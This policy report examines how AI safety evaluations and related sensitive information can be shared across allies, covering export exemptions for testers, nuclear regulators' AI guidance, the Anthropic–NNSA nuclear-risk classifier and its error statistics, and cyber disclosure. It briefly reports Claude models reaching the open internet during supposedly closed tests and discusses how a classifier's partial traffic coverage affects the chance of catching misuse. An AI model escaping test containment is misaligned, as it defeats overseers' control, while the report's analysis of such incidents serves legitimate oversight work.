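The 26 June letter comes closest to a model for an exemption. It named the permitted organisations and covered their foreign employees, so a company could check a list of organisations instead of every user's nationality. An exemption for testers could do the same for AISI and other allied institutes. It should also cover contractors, because the letter mentions only employees and an institute may bring in outside experts for a few weeks.

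The letter was much too narrow in other ways, because it applied to one company and one model, and Anthropic had launched the next version by September. A useful exemption would cover every developer and any model the developer is willing to submit, including unreleased versions and versions with reduced safeguards. It would allow supervised access but not a copy of the weights. The department should also publish it as a general rule, so that institutes don't have to ask each company for the terms of its private letter.

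The permitted purpose should be to measure what a model can do, test its safeguards and report the results. A ban on using the model to break into systems without permission, like the condition in the US rule on cyber security exports, would keep the exemption from covering intelligence operations. The exemption must also allow AISI to send its findings to the developer and the US government. If AISI may share a summary with Japan or Canada, the exemption should make that clear.

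The Commerce Department could reasonably attach security conditions, such as named users, records of every session and prompt reports of any leak. A separate condition should cover containment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic reviewed four incidents and found that Claude models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its own evaluations and acknowledged that work remained.

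Even with full legal permission, AISI could have no time to test a model before launch if US testers used all 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 and the company launched the next day. An exemption that let allied testing begin after ten days would give AISI almost three weeks. US testers would still see the model first, which was the stated purpose of the September request.

The government will want the power to withdraw the exemption, and it should be able to do so immediately if a tester's systems are compromised. In other cases, a notice period would let the institute finish its test and pass on its findings. Under the June letter, Lutnick could remove an organisation at any time, which makes it risky for an institute to plan a five-month project around a particular model.

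A short version of the exemption might let a developer give the listed institutes, including their employees and contractors of any nationality, supervised access to any AI model for evaluation without a licence, whether or not the model has been released. The conditions on security, timing and withdrawal would follow. The exemption should also confirm that ordinary test answers need no separate Commerce Department licence. It could not waive the Energy Department's Part 810 rule or the laws on Restricted Data, so a test about reactors or weapons might still need other permission.

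An exemption of this kind would have protected AISI from the order of 12 June, but not from the request in September, which involved no licence. To prevent another such request, the White House would have to promise to raise any objection to allied testing through the published withdrawal procedure, not through private requests to companies. Courts could not enforce this promise, but if a company then turned AISI away, British officials could ask Washington whether it had used the procedure and find out whether their disagreement was with the government or the company.

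## Shared guidance on AI used in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators meet few of these obstacles when they exchange advice about AI inside power plants. They mostly share practice guidance and test methods, which they can publish because these contain no weapons knowledge or details of real plants. They have published a good deal since 2024, but none of it yet shows how an operator can prove that AI is safe enough for a reactor's most important functions.

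### The three-regulator paper

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began an informal partnership on new technologies in March 2022, according to the Canadian commission's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. The partnership's main product is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which sets out principles for developers, operators and regulators.

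The paper sorts AI systems by how much a failure could harm safety or security and by how much the system does without a person. An autonomous system, in this sense, can respond to situations that nobody programmed it to handle. Equipment that shuts a reactor down when a measurement passes a fixed limit is only automatic, because it follows a rule that engineers wrote in advance.

| | AI advises and people decide | AI acts, with little or no human involvement |
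|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Most freedom to use AI | Keep the model up to date, since people have less time to correct it |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety or security** | Check outputs thoroughly before acting on them | AI must work properly, or sturdier equipment must contain its failures |

Autonomy matters mainly because it limits the time people have to check a system's output. An engineer can spend a week checking an AI tool's advice on a design, but nobody can check a control system's decisions one by one as it makes them. The regulators put no numbers on either scale, so operators have to judge where a system belongs on each.

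The regulators are also concerned about how staff will behave. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and check a suspicious meter against another instrument, but many AI systems don't let them see how an output was produced. Staff may then second-guess everything the system does, or trust it so completely that they stop checking and are no longer a useful backup. The regulators want developers to work out how someone will notice that a person needs to step in, how that person will take control, and when control can return to the AI.

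An AI system's performance can also decline without anyone modifying the system. If the plant's equipment or operating conditions change, the live data may stop resembling the data the model learned from, which engineers call data drift. Retraining can fix this but may introduce new errors. Moving a model to another location is also risky because the data there may differ from its training data. The paper gives the example of a camera system that learned to spot fires in an auxiliary building and might perform differently in a room full of safety equipment.

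All this has to go into the safety case, the operator's written argument and evidence that a system is safe enough. Engineers can often estimate how likely a conventional part is to fail. The regulators say no method exists for doing this with an AI component, and that testing alone isn't enough because these systems are too complex. They suggest relying on the equipment around the AI for assurance, for example a simple conventional device that blocks any output outside a safe range. If simpler technology can do the whole job, the operator may not need AI.

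### One low-risk use and one high-risk use

The regulators' example of a low-risk use is a tool that uses a turbine's maintenance records to suggest which jobs the plant could skip. If engineers review each suggestion, the tool has little autonomy, and a mistake doesn't directly affect the reactor. But too little maintenance could cause the turbine to stop unexpectedly more often. The reactor might then shut down too, which would put unnecessary demands on its safety systems. A sensible operator would record which jobs it dropped, compare the number of turbine stoppages before and after, and restore the jobs if the number rose.

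AI that optimises a reactor's control and protection algorithms is at the other extreme. The operator would start by listing the existing standards for control rooms and safety software and finding where they don't fit AI. It could then limit the commands the AI can give and keep a separate, conventional system that shuts the reactor down whatever the AI does. It would also need to train staff to take over from the AI. If conventional equipment could not contain an AI failure, the operator would find it very hard to justify using the AI.

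The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and a system that one regulator accepts may still need a full assessment by the others. It also excludes the risk that attackers will use AI to break into a plant's computers. That omission looks more serious now than in 2024, because recent models have broken into a simulated company network without human help.

### What the regulators have done since

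The three have not published a joint follow-up to their 2024 paper. In November 2026 the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still presented that paper as the result of their joint work. They have taken the work further in a larger group, the International RegLab Project, which regulators or technical bodies in France, Japan, South Korea and Spain also support. RegLab is a "regulatory sandbox", an exercise in which regulators, operators and developers work through a possible use of technology before anyone applies for permission. About 30 people attended its first in-person workshop, in Toronto in October 2025, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AI in nuclear operations*.

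Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how project participants developed a use case for AI that monitors live plant data for signs of trouble, and then a mock safety and security case for it. Because the use case was hypothetical, a regulator from one country could question every detail without an operator from another having to reveal details of its plant.

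The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* records that participants wanted AI systems to give explanations an auditor could check. They concluded that explanations are not enough where failure could seriously affect safety, and that the plant still needs independent layers of protection. They also wanted better evidence that the data behind a model represent the plant, and recommended working groups on testing standards and common labels for data. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2025) listed AI and cyber security among the topics for 2026 and 2027, which could cover part of what the 2024 paper left out.

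Britain has also tried the four categories on real industry proposals. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes seven months of work on AI that finds defects in X-ray images of welds and AI that sorts nuclear waste. For each system, the participants drafted part of a mock case around three claims: that the requirements are clear, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. They found no fundamental conflict with British rules, but they did find practical problems. For example, the weld tool was short of training examples because nuclear manufacturers produce few bad welds.

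The same report cites research that had not yet found a suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI where a failure would have significant consequences, but the British regulator sees signs that careful system design may be enough in some applications. The regulators have therefore made progress on modest uses of AI, but much less on those where foreign experience would be most valuable.

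### Proposals for nuclear security

Regulators' work on AI has concentrated on accidents rather than theft and sabotage, which are the concern of nuclear security. The most detailed proposals on AI in nuclear security come from *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025), a report published by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The report collects the views of 15 experts on what the NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security should do about AI. The experts' priorities were physical security monitoring, cyber security and the detection of insiders. They cited the 2014 sabotage of Belgium's Doel-4 reactor as showing the limits of badge records and camera footage.

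The report ranks six activities. Three would mainly involve sharing test methods: frameworks for testing particular kinds of AI, guidance on evaluating it, and help for foreign partners in writing their own rules and checks. Case studies from early users and training for security staff would involve sharing practical guidance. The remaining activity, developing realistic scenarios for testing security systems, would involve sharing test content.

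The scenarios need the most care, because a realistic test of a fence and its cameras has to describe how someone might get past them. The office could probably share scenarios about an invented site fairly widely. A scenario based on a real plant might be Safeguards Information in the US and should stay with the people responsible for protecting that plant. Baweja and colleagues do not propose rules for who may see each kind.

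The experts mostly did not want the office to build its own AI, host other people's data or test large numbers of products. One accepted that the office would have to do some testing to be able to teach it, but did not want it to produce "a matrix of acceptable or unacceptable things". This plan would therefore involve little sharing of test results. That avoids publishing a list of weak products, but a small foreign regulator might find such a list more useful than a course on testing.

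The report also suggests a shared testbed, where foreign partners could watch Americans evaluate cameras, video analysis and access controls. This looks like the best of the ideas, since visitors would learn the method on equipment that isn't protecting a real site. But the experts all came from US national laboratories, so the report is weak evidence of what foreign partners want. The experts also disagreed about language models. Some thought the models could summarise incident reports or write training exercises, while one saw "no clear use case" for them.

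### The IAEA and a proposed observatory

The IAEA has the widest reach of any body working on AI in nuclear plants. Its working group has 30 member states and more than 130 experts, according to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations*. Seven task forces cover subjects such as cyber security, training, human factors and benchmarking (comparing AI tools on the same tasks). The agency scheduled a five-day meeting in Vienna on their work, starting on 30 November 2026. It invited working group members and states that run nuclear plants, are building their first or have advanced plans for one. China and Russia both run plants, so the presentations must be safe to share with rival states.

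Practice guidance and general test methods pass that check easily. The benchmarking group may find it harder, because a good benchmark needs test content and the best comes from real plants. The IAEA's research project on weaknesses in nuclear AI systems raises a similar problem because, according to Digital Watch, research organisations from every member state may apply to join. These organisations can safely develop a general method together, but if it reveals a flaw in a product that plants already use, the supplier should hear about it before the other participants do.

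Another proposal is to collect information about who is using AI and for what. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, argue that nobody has a good record of this, particularly of staff who use chatbots to analyse data or write technical reports. They want to run an annual international survey, publish the findings on a website and hold workshops that include the public. For uses that companies cannot disclose, they suggest a confidential review board that would publish only summaries of trends.

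The observatory would mostly share guidance on practice. It might reveal, for instance, that many plants had started using AI for the same task without telling each other. But people who use a chatbot against company rules may not admit it in a survey, and companies would get little in return for describing their inventions. A summary of trends would also come too late to help an operator that has just installed a faulty tool.

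### The US–China expert meeting

American and Chinese experts also discussed AI in nuclear plants, though not on behalf of their governments, in Vienna on 5 December 2025, just after the IAEA's first symposium on AI and nuclear energy. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2025) is the chair's summary of the meeting, which the centre organised with VCDNP and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre.

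The most practical recommendation was to develop guidelines for using AI in the design, operation and maintenance of nuclear facilities. The experts also recommended that the two countries align their export controls, share security best practices and set up a working group on civil nuclear cooperation. Other proposals included countering the misuse of nuclear technology by non-state actors and designing reactors so that the IAEA can more easily apply its safeguards (checks on nuclear material).

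The experts noted that the IAEA symposium had not covered safeguards, and that meetings of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's members had never discussed AI in any depth. Their own summary also leaves out any exchange of tests of general AI models, test results or access to the models. The recommendations would mainly lead to the sharing of practice guidance, and perhaps some warnings about misuse.

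That is probably a realistic limit, since the chair's summary expected cooperation mostly on technical subjects and preventing incidents. Both countries could publish a general guide, but Part 810 would still limit what Americans could add to it in conversation. The meeting shows that experts on both sides can agree on an agenda, but not that either government will adopt it.

### Where the method ends and the plant begins

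In practice, methods for assessing an AI tool can be shared, but what an assessment found at a particular plant must stay protected. One of the experts Baweja and colleagues consulted had tested commercial video-analysis products against simulated intrusions at a guarded perimeter. The hard part was comparing their detection rates and false alarms fairly.

Suppose two products each detect 95 of 100 staged intrusions, but one raises two false alarms a day and the other raises forty. Guards will soon start ignoring the second product, so its detection rate alone is misleading. A published guide can explain why testers should report false alarms as well as detections. It can also cover how many trials to run, how to vary the weather and light, and how to keep the supplier from seeing the test footage beforehand. This information would not help someone break into a particular site.

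The operator should keep its own records private, even from a friendly foreign operator that uses the same product, except for a particular detail needed to fix a fault. The site layout shows where the cameras are, the sensor recordings show what they can see, and the alarm settings show how much the system ignores. Sharing a list of the five missed intrusions would be even worse.

Data from ordinary equipment, such as a pump's vibration readings, are less dangerous but still hard to obtain. The IAEA explains in its 2025 report that operators often lack AI specialists, while universities and AI companies lack the data. It suggests removing identifying details, masking sensitive values and getting export licences where necessary. Operators could also share records from retired plants, or let developers test their tools on site so that the data never leave. On-site trials seem the safest of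 these options for a working plant, though each developer would have to visit each plant.

An invented plant teaches the method well, but it cannot replace these data. The IAEA accepts artificial data for early training and for extreme conditions that would be unsafe to create, but advises against testing with artificial data alone. A foreign operator that copies the published method in full therefore still has to run its own trial before trusting the tool.

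### When AI fails at a named plant

Sharing information is difficult when AI fails at a real plant, because other operators need to know quickly but the details they need may be sensitive. For example, staff might replace a sensor, the new readings might look slightly different, and a monitoring tool might then miss a pump that is about to fail.

The nuclear industry has shared information about accidents and safety problems for decades. Verma and Williams quote an industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". One disaster can turn the public against reactors worldwide. After Chernobyl, operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, where they share event reports in confidence. Governments exchange reports through a separate system run by the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, which restrict access to the reports but publish the general lessons.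 The US also publishes many operators' reports of safety events, naming the plant but withholding protected security details.

Reporting of an AI failure could follow the same pattern. The regulator would get the full account, and the tool's supplier would get what it needed to fix the fault. Other plants using the tool would learn which product and version had failed, that a sensor change had caused the failure, and what to check. They would not need the alarm settings or a network map. The public could learn the plant's name, the consequences and the general cause, normally after the repair. If an attacker had caused the failure, the operator would have good reason to keep the cause confidential for longer.

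The pattern doesn't fit AI perfectly. Leaving out a plant's name protects it only if many plants use the same tool, and most AI in the industry is still in pilot projects. Anyone who knows which operator bought the product could identify the plant. Suppliers may also be outside the operators' network, and the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation warns that their intellectual property can make it harder for a plant to get evidence about a product. An operator should settle this before buying, with a contract that lets it tell other users about a failure.

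Slow reporting is a bigger problem. US operators must notify the NRC of serious events within hours, but they have 60 days to file the written report that explains what happened. The same AI tool may run at many plants, and the three regulators warned that such systems could all fail from a common cause. A short alert through the operators' network, sent within a day or two and corrected later, would be more useful than a polished report two months later.

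Regulators also need to find AI failures among thousands of ordinary ones. The NRC is working with French and German partners on software that classifies text, and the American part of the project applies it to event reports. The software will help only if the report's author mentioned the AI. Reporting forms could include questions about whether an AI system was involved, which version it was, and what had changed at the plant since the system was last tested.

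## Tests of whether AI helps people misuse nuclear knowledge

Tests of whether a chatbot helps people misuse nuclear knowledge are harder to share than tests of a power plant's AI, because both the questions and the marking may depend on secrets. With a power plant, a regulator can explain how it tested the AI without describing the plant. Anthropic and the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, partly solved the problem for chatbot tests in 2024 and 2025.

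### Taking the model to the secrets

The NNSA could judge which answers about nuclear weapons were dangerous but could not freely explain its reasons to Anthropic, so the agency tested the model itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024. Anthropic had prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment.

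In a setting like this, testers can ask questions they could never type into a public website and check the answers against what the government knows. But the test log may have to stay there too.

The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could do their own testing. Both models are now several generations old, so even the full findings would reveal little about what current models can do.

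### From a list of indicators to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to use it, but does not name the level.

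Anthropic turned the list into a safeguard classifier. It tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, partly because of the NNSA's secrecy rules and partly to avoid exposing users' conversations. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic also used the synthetic prompts for training.

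Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts.

These scores are good, but the test favored the classifier. A developer who adjusts a classifier after each round of testing can end up fitting it to that style of prompt, and Anthropic does not say whether the final scores came from new prompts. The NNSA's view of what is dangerous also shaped both the classifier and the test, so the scores show that the classifier applies that view fairly accurately but can't show whether the agency overlooked something.

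### What "no false alarms" can prove

Anthropic did not publish the split between harmful and benign prompts, but its published percentages are enough to estimate it. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other errors, and these misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives a harmful share of about 73%, which leaves about 27% benign. The published figures would fit, for example, a set of 231 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 12, and 85 benign prompts.

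Eighty-five benign conversations are a small sample for measuring a rare error. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of benign conversations, the chance that it flags none of 85 is (1 − *p*)⁸⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test is compatible with any false-alarm rate from zero up to about 3.5%. At 3.5%, a million ordinary nuclear conversations would produce about 35,000 false alarms.

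The true rate may be far lower, and the difference matters a lot because real attempts at misuse are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people with dangerous aims each hold one conversation alongside the million ordinary ones. The classifier would flag about 95 of those 100 conversations.

| True false-alarm rate | False alarms per million benign conversations | Share of flags that are real |
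|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | About 1 in 370 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

A team could review the flags in the bottom row by hand. The top row would produce so many false alarms that the team would need another automatic filter or would soon stop paying attention.

The calculation also assumes that the benign prompts resemble real conversations, but Anthropic found that real traffic was "more complex and surprising". During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together for more context. The false-alarm rate after this step matters more to users than the rate before it, but Anthropic published neither rate for real traffic.

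The catch rate is also uncertain, because a score of 94.8% on about 230 harmful prompts is compatible with a true rate between roughly 91% and 97%. Coverage is a larger unknown, because at launch the classifier monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If it monitored a tenth of conversations, it would catch about a tenth of the dangerous ones at most, however accurate it was. In one encouraging result from live use, the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were running routine tests and did not know it was active. Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent.

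Allies could help measure false alarms without seeing any secrets. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarm, and anyone can write a harmless question about cancer treatment or arms treaties. If each of the ten members of the international network of AI institutes supplied 300 prompts, the test would also cover more languages and more kinds of nuclear work. For instance, reprocessing spent fuel is ordinary industrial work in France, but a filter based on American examples might flag an engineer's questions about it.

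### Whether the work continues

The partnership became uncertain in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. A judge later ruled that the administration's attempts to ban Anthropic were unlawful, and some government work has resumed. Poulson reports in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* that the company regained its status as a federal contractor in June and that the Federal Communications Commission restarted a trial of Claude in July. Neither event shows that the NNSA has resumed testing.

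It is also unclear whether the classifier is still in use. The ban concerned the government's use of Claude, while the classifier monitors Anthropic's own traffic using a list of indicators the company already has. Anthropic therefore had no obvious reason to switch it off, though the company may have replaced it or merged it into a newer safeguard. Keeping the classifier accurate would be harder without the NNSA, because Anthropic can maintain the software by itself but can't tell whether the indicators still suit models much more capable than those the agency tested.

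An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, but FedScoop's report does not name any that had done so. OpenAI has its own partnership with the US national laboratories, which includes work on nuclear weapons security, but using a model for security work is different from testing whether it helps people misuse nuclear knowledge. If each company runs such tests with its own prompts and its own definition of danger, a foreign government will struggle to compare the scores.

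### Who received what

The project involved all six kinds of information, and the partners treated them differently. The last column of the table is partly inference, because the NNSA has not listed what it kept.

| Kind of information | Shared between the partners | Promised to the Forum | Public | Probably still secret or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice guidance | How a company and a weapons agency can work together | The general approach | An outline | Security arrangements |
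| Test methods | The cycle of building, checking and refining | The general approach | An outline | The NNSA's detailed red-teaming methods |
| Test content | Indicators, example prompts and synthetic prompts | Nothing specific | None | Classified questions and reference answers |
| Test results | Classifier results and the NNSA's checks on them | Nothing specific | Three overall percentages | Red-teaming findings |
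| Incident and vulnerability reports | Feedback on the classifier's errors | Nothing specific | The false alarms about the Middle East | Any specific weaknesses in Claude |
| Model access | Claude, inside a top-secret environment | None | The ordinary product | The NNSA's sessions with the model |

The indicators contain some of the NNSA's expertise in a form that a private company can use. Anthropic promised the Frontier Model Forum only its "approach", not the indicators themselves. It also presented the project as a blueprint that any developer could follow in partnership with the NNSA, which suggests that a company wanting the indicators would have to ask the agency.

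Anthropic's announcement and the press reports about it do not name any non-US government or company that received the indicators. The NNSA could have given them privately to Britain, with which it already exchanges weapons knowledge, and would have had little reason to announce it. For other allies the obstacle may be practical. Anthropic does not say which legal category the indicators belong to, so an outsider cannot tell whether sharing them would need an export licence, a promise of confidentiality or only the NNSA's agreement. The question could arise even inside the Forum, because its founding members, though American companies, employ foreign engineers, and Google does much of its AI research in London.

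### The Forum's work on materials and plants

The Frontier Model Forum's own nuclear work avoids weapons knowledge. In 2025 it held workshops with VCDNP, a research organisation in Vienna, for experts on AI and on nuclear security. The experts advised that weapons risks are hard to assess without classified information, so the workshops concentrated on the security of nuclear materials and facilities, which any attacker would have to overcome first. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) sets out the initial findings.

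The experts considered the most serious outcomes to be the theft of material that someone might use in a nuclear device and sabotage that harms people and the environment. They expected AI to make existing threats worse rather than create new ones. Because physical barriers and several independent layers of security protect nuclear sites, the Forum thinks the sector is better defended against misuse of AI than biology or cyber security.

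The experts worried most about information. The civil nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety, which carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them one at a time. A model can gather and combine them in minutes. The experts also thought AI might help someone plan an attack or deceive a plant's staff. None of these abilities is specific to nuclear sites, so power grids and chemical plants face much the same problem.

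The Frontier Model Forum therefore concludes that testing the security of plants may be more useful than testing the abilities of AI models, because a malicious actor's main difficulty is getting nuclear material, not knowledge. Facts about nuclear security that are harmful in isolation are also hard to find, so a classifier that detects talk of weapons could work perfectly and still not address the threat to plants.

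The Forum calls these findings preliminary. They come from expert discussions, and the Forum reports no model tests or probability estimates. Its members sell AI models, so they benefit from a conclusion that puts more of the work on plant operators. Still, the point about material is hard to dispute, and it came from nuclear security specialists as well as the AI companies.

Secrecy is still a problem when tests concentrate on plants. The Forum accepts that much of the important information about threats and weaknesses is sensitive or classified, and that companies struggle to design realistic tests or set thresholds without it. It plans to design evaluations that contain no sensitive information. Plant security is a better subject for international work than weapons knowledge, because only a few governments can judge an answer about weapons. Every country with a reactor needs to prevent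 theft and sabotage, and regulators already know how to build exercises around fictional plants.

The Forum also suggests limiting the information available to models. Developers could remove some information from training data, though whether this works is still an open research question, and the industry could publish less about its sites. Publishing less would hurt foreign operators and local residents, who use the same documents to learn about safety.

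### Can a model reveal secrets it never saw?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier protects anyone. Khlaaf regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon as security theatre, and argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, on this view, it has none to reveal and the classifier has nothing to block.

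Khlaaf is probably right that Claude's training data contained few real secrets, since the NNSA took care not to give Anthropic any and most of what a model learns comes from public text. Claude might still be able to produce something the government would want to keep secret. Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. Three years later, it tried to stop Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb, which also drew on public science. Nobody built a weapon from either, so the cases don't prove that one would have worked. But they show that people can combine public facts into something officials consider secret, and a capable model might do the same.

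A model can also be dangerous without revealing any secret, for example by explaining difficult public material to someone who would otherwise have given up. Today's models are also better at working out things nobody told them, as their success against the UK institute's simulated company network showed. Khlaaf's premise fits them less well than it fits a system that mostly repeats its training data.

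This evidence shows that a model could help, but not how much. The NNSA and Anthropic have published no measure of uplift, and the Forum's finding about materials gives a separate reason for Khlaaf's scepticism, because no chatbot can supply the material. The public evidence doesn't show whether the NNSA's testers found that Claude added almost nothing, which would make the classifier an easy precaution against later models, or found something serious that needed an urgent fix.

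Some monitoring could be justified even for a model that can't provide useful help, because a person who keeps asking it for help with a weapon has revealed an intention. The company can then close the account or investigate further. This reasoning supports monitoring to find dangerous users, but it doesn't support blocking answers, and it is much weaker if most of the flagged users are students.

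Khlaaf's objection also depends on the secrets staying out of the models. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), an AI Now Institute report that Khlaaf co-wrote, warns that they may not. Technology companies are offering AI to write licensing documents for reactors, and Microsoft has said that this needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as old records. The report argues that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data would retain some of it, which an attacker might then extract. It adds that AI companies lack the expertise to recognise nuclear secrets or manage their misuse.

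The report sometimes treats two risks as one. If an engineer pastes a document into a chatbot, the company's servers hold a copy, but the document does not enter the model's weights unless the company later trains on it. A contract can forbid that training but cannot prevent theft of the copy. The warning about training is sound, and before any test an ally can usefully ask whether anyone has trained this version of the model on protected nuclear data. If so, testers looking for secrets have much more to find, and access to the weights becomes far more sensitive.

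The NNSA project avoided this danger because the agency examined the model on its own premises and released only a list it had cleared for sharing. A company wanting a better filter might ask for more detailed indicators, or for permission to train on classified examples. Either step could improve the filter but also make the company's systems more attractive to spies.

### Checking a risk model that outsiders cannot see

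Another complaint is that outsiders cannot check the project's risk model, its account of who might misuse Claude, how it would help them and how much difference that would make. The NNSA both chose the indicators and confirmed the labels in the test. An independent physicist can recalculate the 96%, but cannot tell whether the harmful prompts resembled anything a serious weapons programme or terrorist group would ask. The NSA's secret benchmark for cyber abilities has the same weakness.

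The usual argument for secrecy is that an adversary could learn from a detailed risk model which obstacles the government thinks AI can remove. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but not to withhold everything, even though the NNSA has no AI product to sell and so is a more independent judge. The Forum published the outcomes it feared and the broad kinds of help it was worried about without describing any particular site's defences. Anthropic and the NNSA could say, in similarly general terms, whether they are mainly concerned about states or small groups, and whether the red-teaming found that Claude provided any help beyond what a good library offers.

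They could also publish the number of benign prompts, the languages they used, the number of real conversations the classifier has flagged and the share of those that reviewers found worrying. Outsiders could then replace the 3.5% ceiling with a proper estimate, and none of these figures contain nuclear knowledge. Publishing the share of traffic that the classifier monitors, however, would let a would-be attacker work out the chance of being noticed. Anthropic could give that figure to allied institutes in confidence.

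Only someone with weapons expertise can check the indicators. British weapons scientists could label the same synthetic prompts without first seeing the NNSA's labels. If the two governments agreed on nearly all the labels, other allies would have some reason to trust the indicators without reading them. Any disagreements would be sensitive, so the scientists would have to settle them in private, but they could publish the rate of agreement.

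## What is shared and withheld in cyber security and biology

The NNSA's nuclear indicators will stay sensitive for decades, but a report of a software flaw is sensitive only until people have fixed it. Biological knowledge is more like nuclear knowledge, because a vaccine against one pathogen takes far longer to deliver than a software update and may not protect people against the next.

### Coordinated disclosure

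Security researchers usually handle a flaw through coordinated disclosure. The researcher privately reports the flaw to the product's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maker confirms the flaw, works out which versions are affected and writes a fix. The maker releases the fix on an agreed date and tells users which versions to update. The researcher publishes the technical details on the same date or a few weeks later.

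Finders often set a deadline, because a maker that could keep a flaw secret forever might never fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. When many products share a flaw, a national cyber agency or a coordination centre can contact all the makers at once.

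The wait matters because releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Each computer stays vulnerable until its owner installs the fix. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly kept for its own operations. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disrupt hospitals across England that had not installed the fix.

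### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs a large share of the world's websites. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found and reported two critical flaws in it, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, including for three older versions they no longer supported.

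Word had leaked before then. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. According to OffSeq, a service that tracks security threats, attempts to exploit the flaws began shortly before the fixes were public. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers but that nobody had seen mass exploitation. OffSeq later reported confirmed attacks on real systems, including devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks, and said millions of servers were still vulnerable.

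The leak may not have caused the early attacks, since an attacker with a good AI model could have found the flaws independently. But it probably made the search easier. An attacker who hears that PHP has a serious flaw knows which code to give to a model, so even a rumour is more useful now than when people had to read the code themselves.

The case also supports sending a warning before the details. The BBC could limit access to its site without knowing how the attack worked. Once the news is public, a maker has little reason to hold back a working fix, and national cyber agencies need to pass on a short warning within hours.

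Telling every government in advance would have been risky. If each organisation that heard about a flaw had an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the fix was ready, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred. PHP runs on servers in every country, so no small group of allies could have protected all its users. A sensible maker would tell the few organisations that can help with the fix and prepare a warning for everyone else.

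### AISI's test of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that foreign governments wanted independent verification to decide how seriously to take the announcement, and that Britain's AISI had early access to the model. AISI had also run the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older models.

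The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two types of test, including "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

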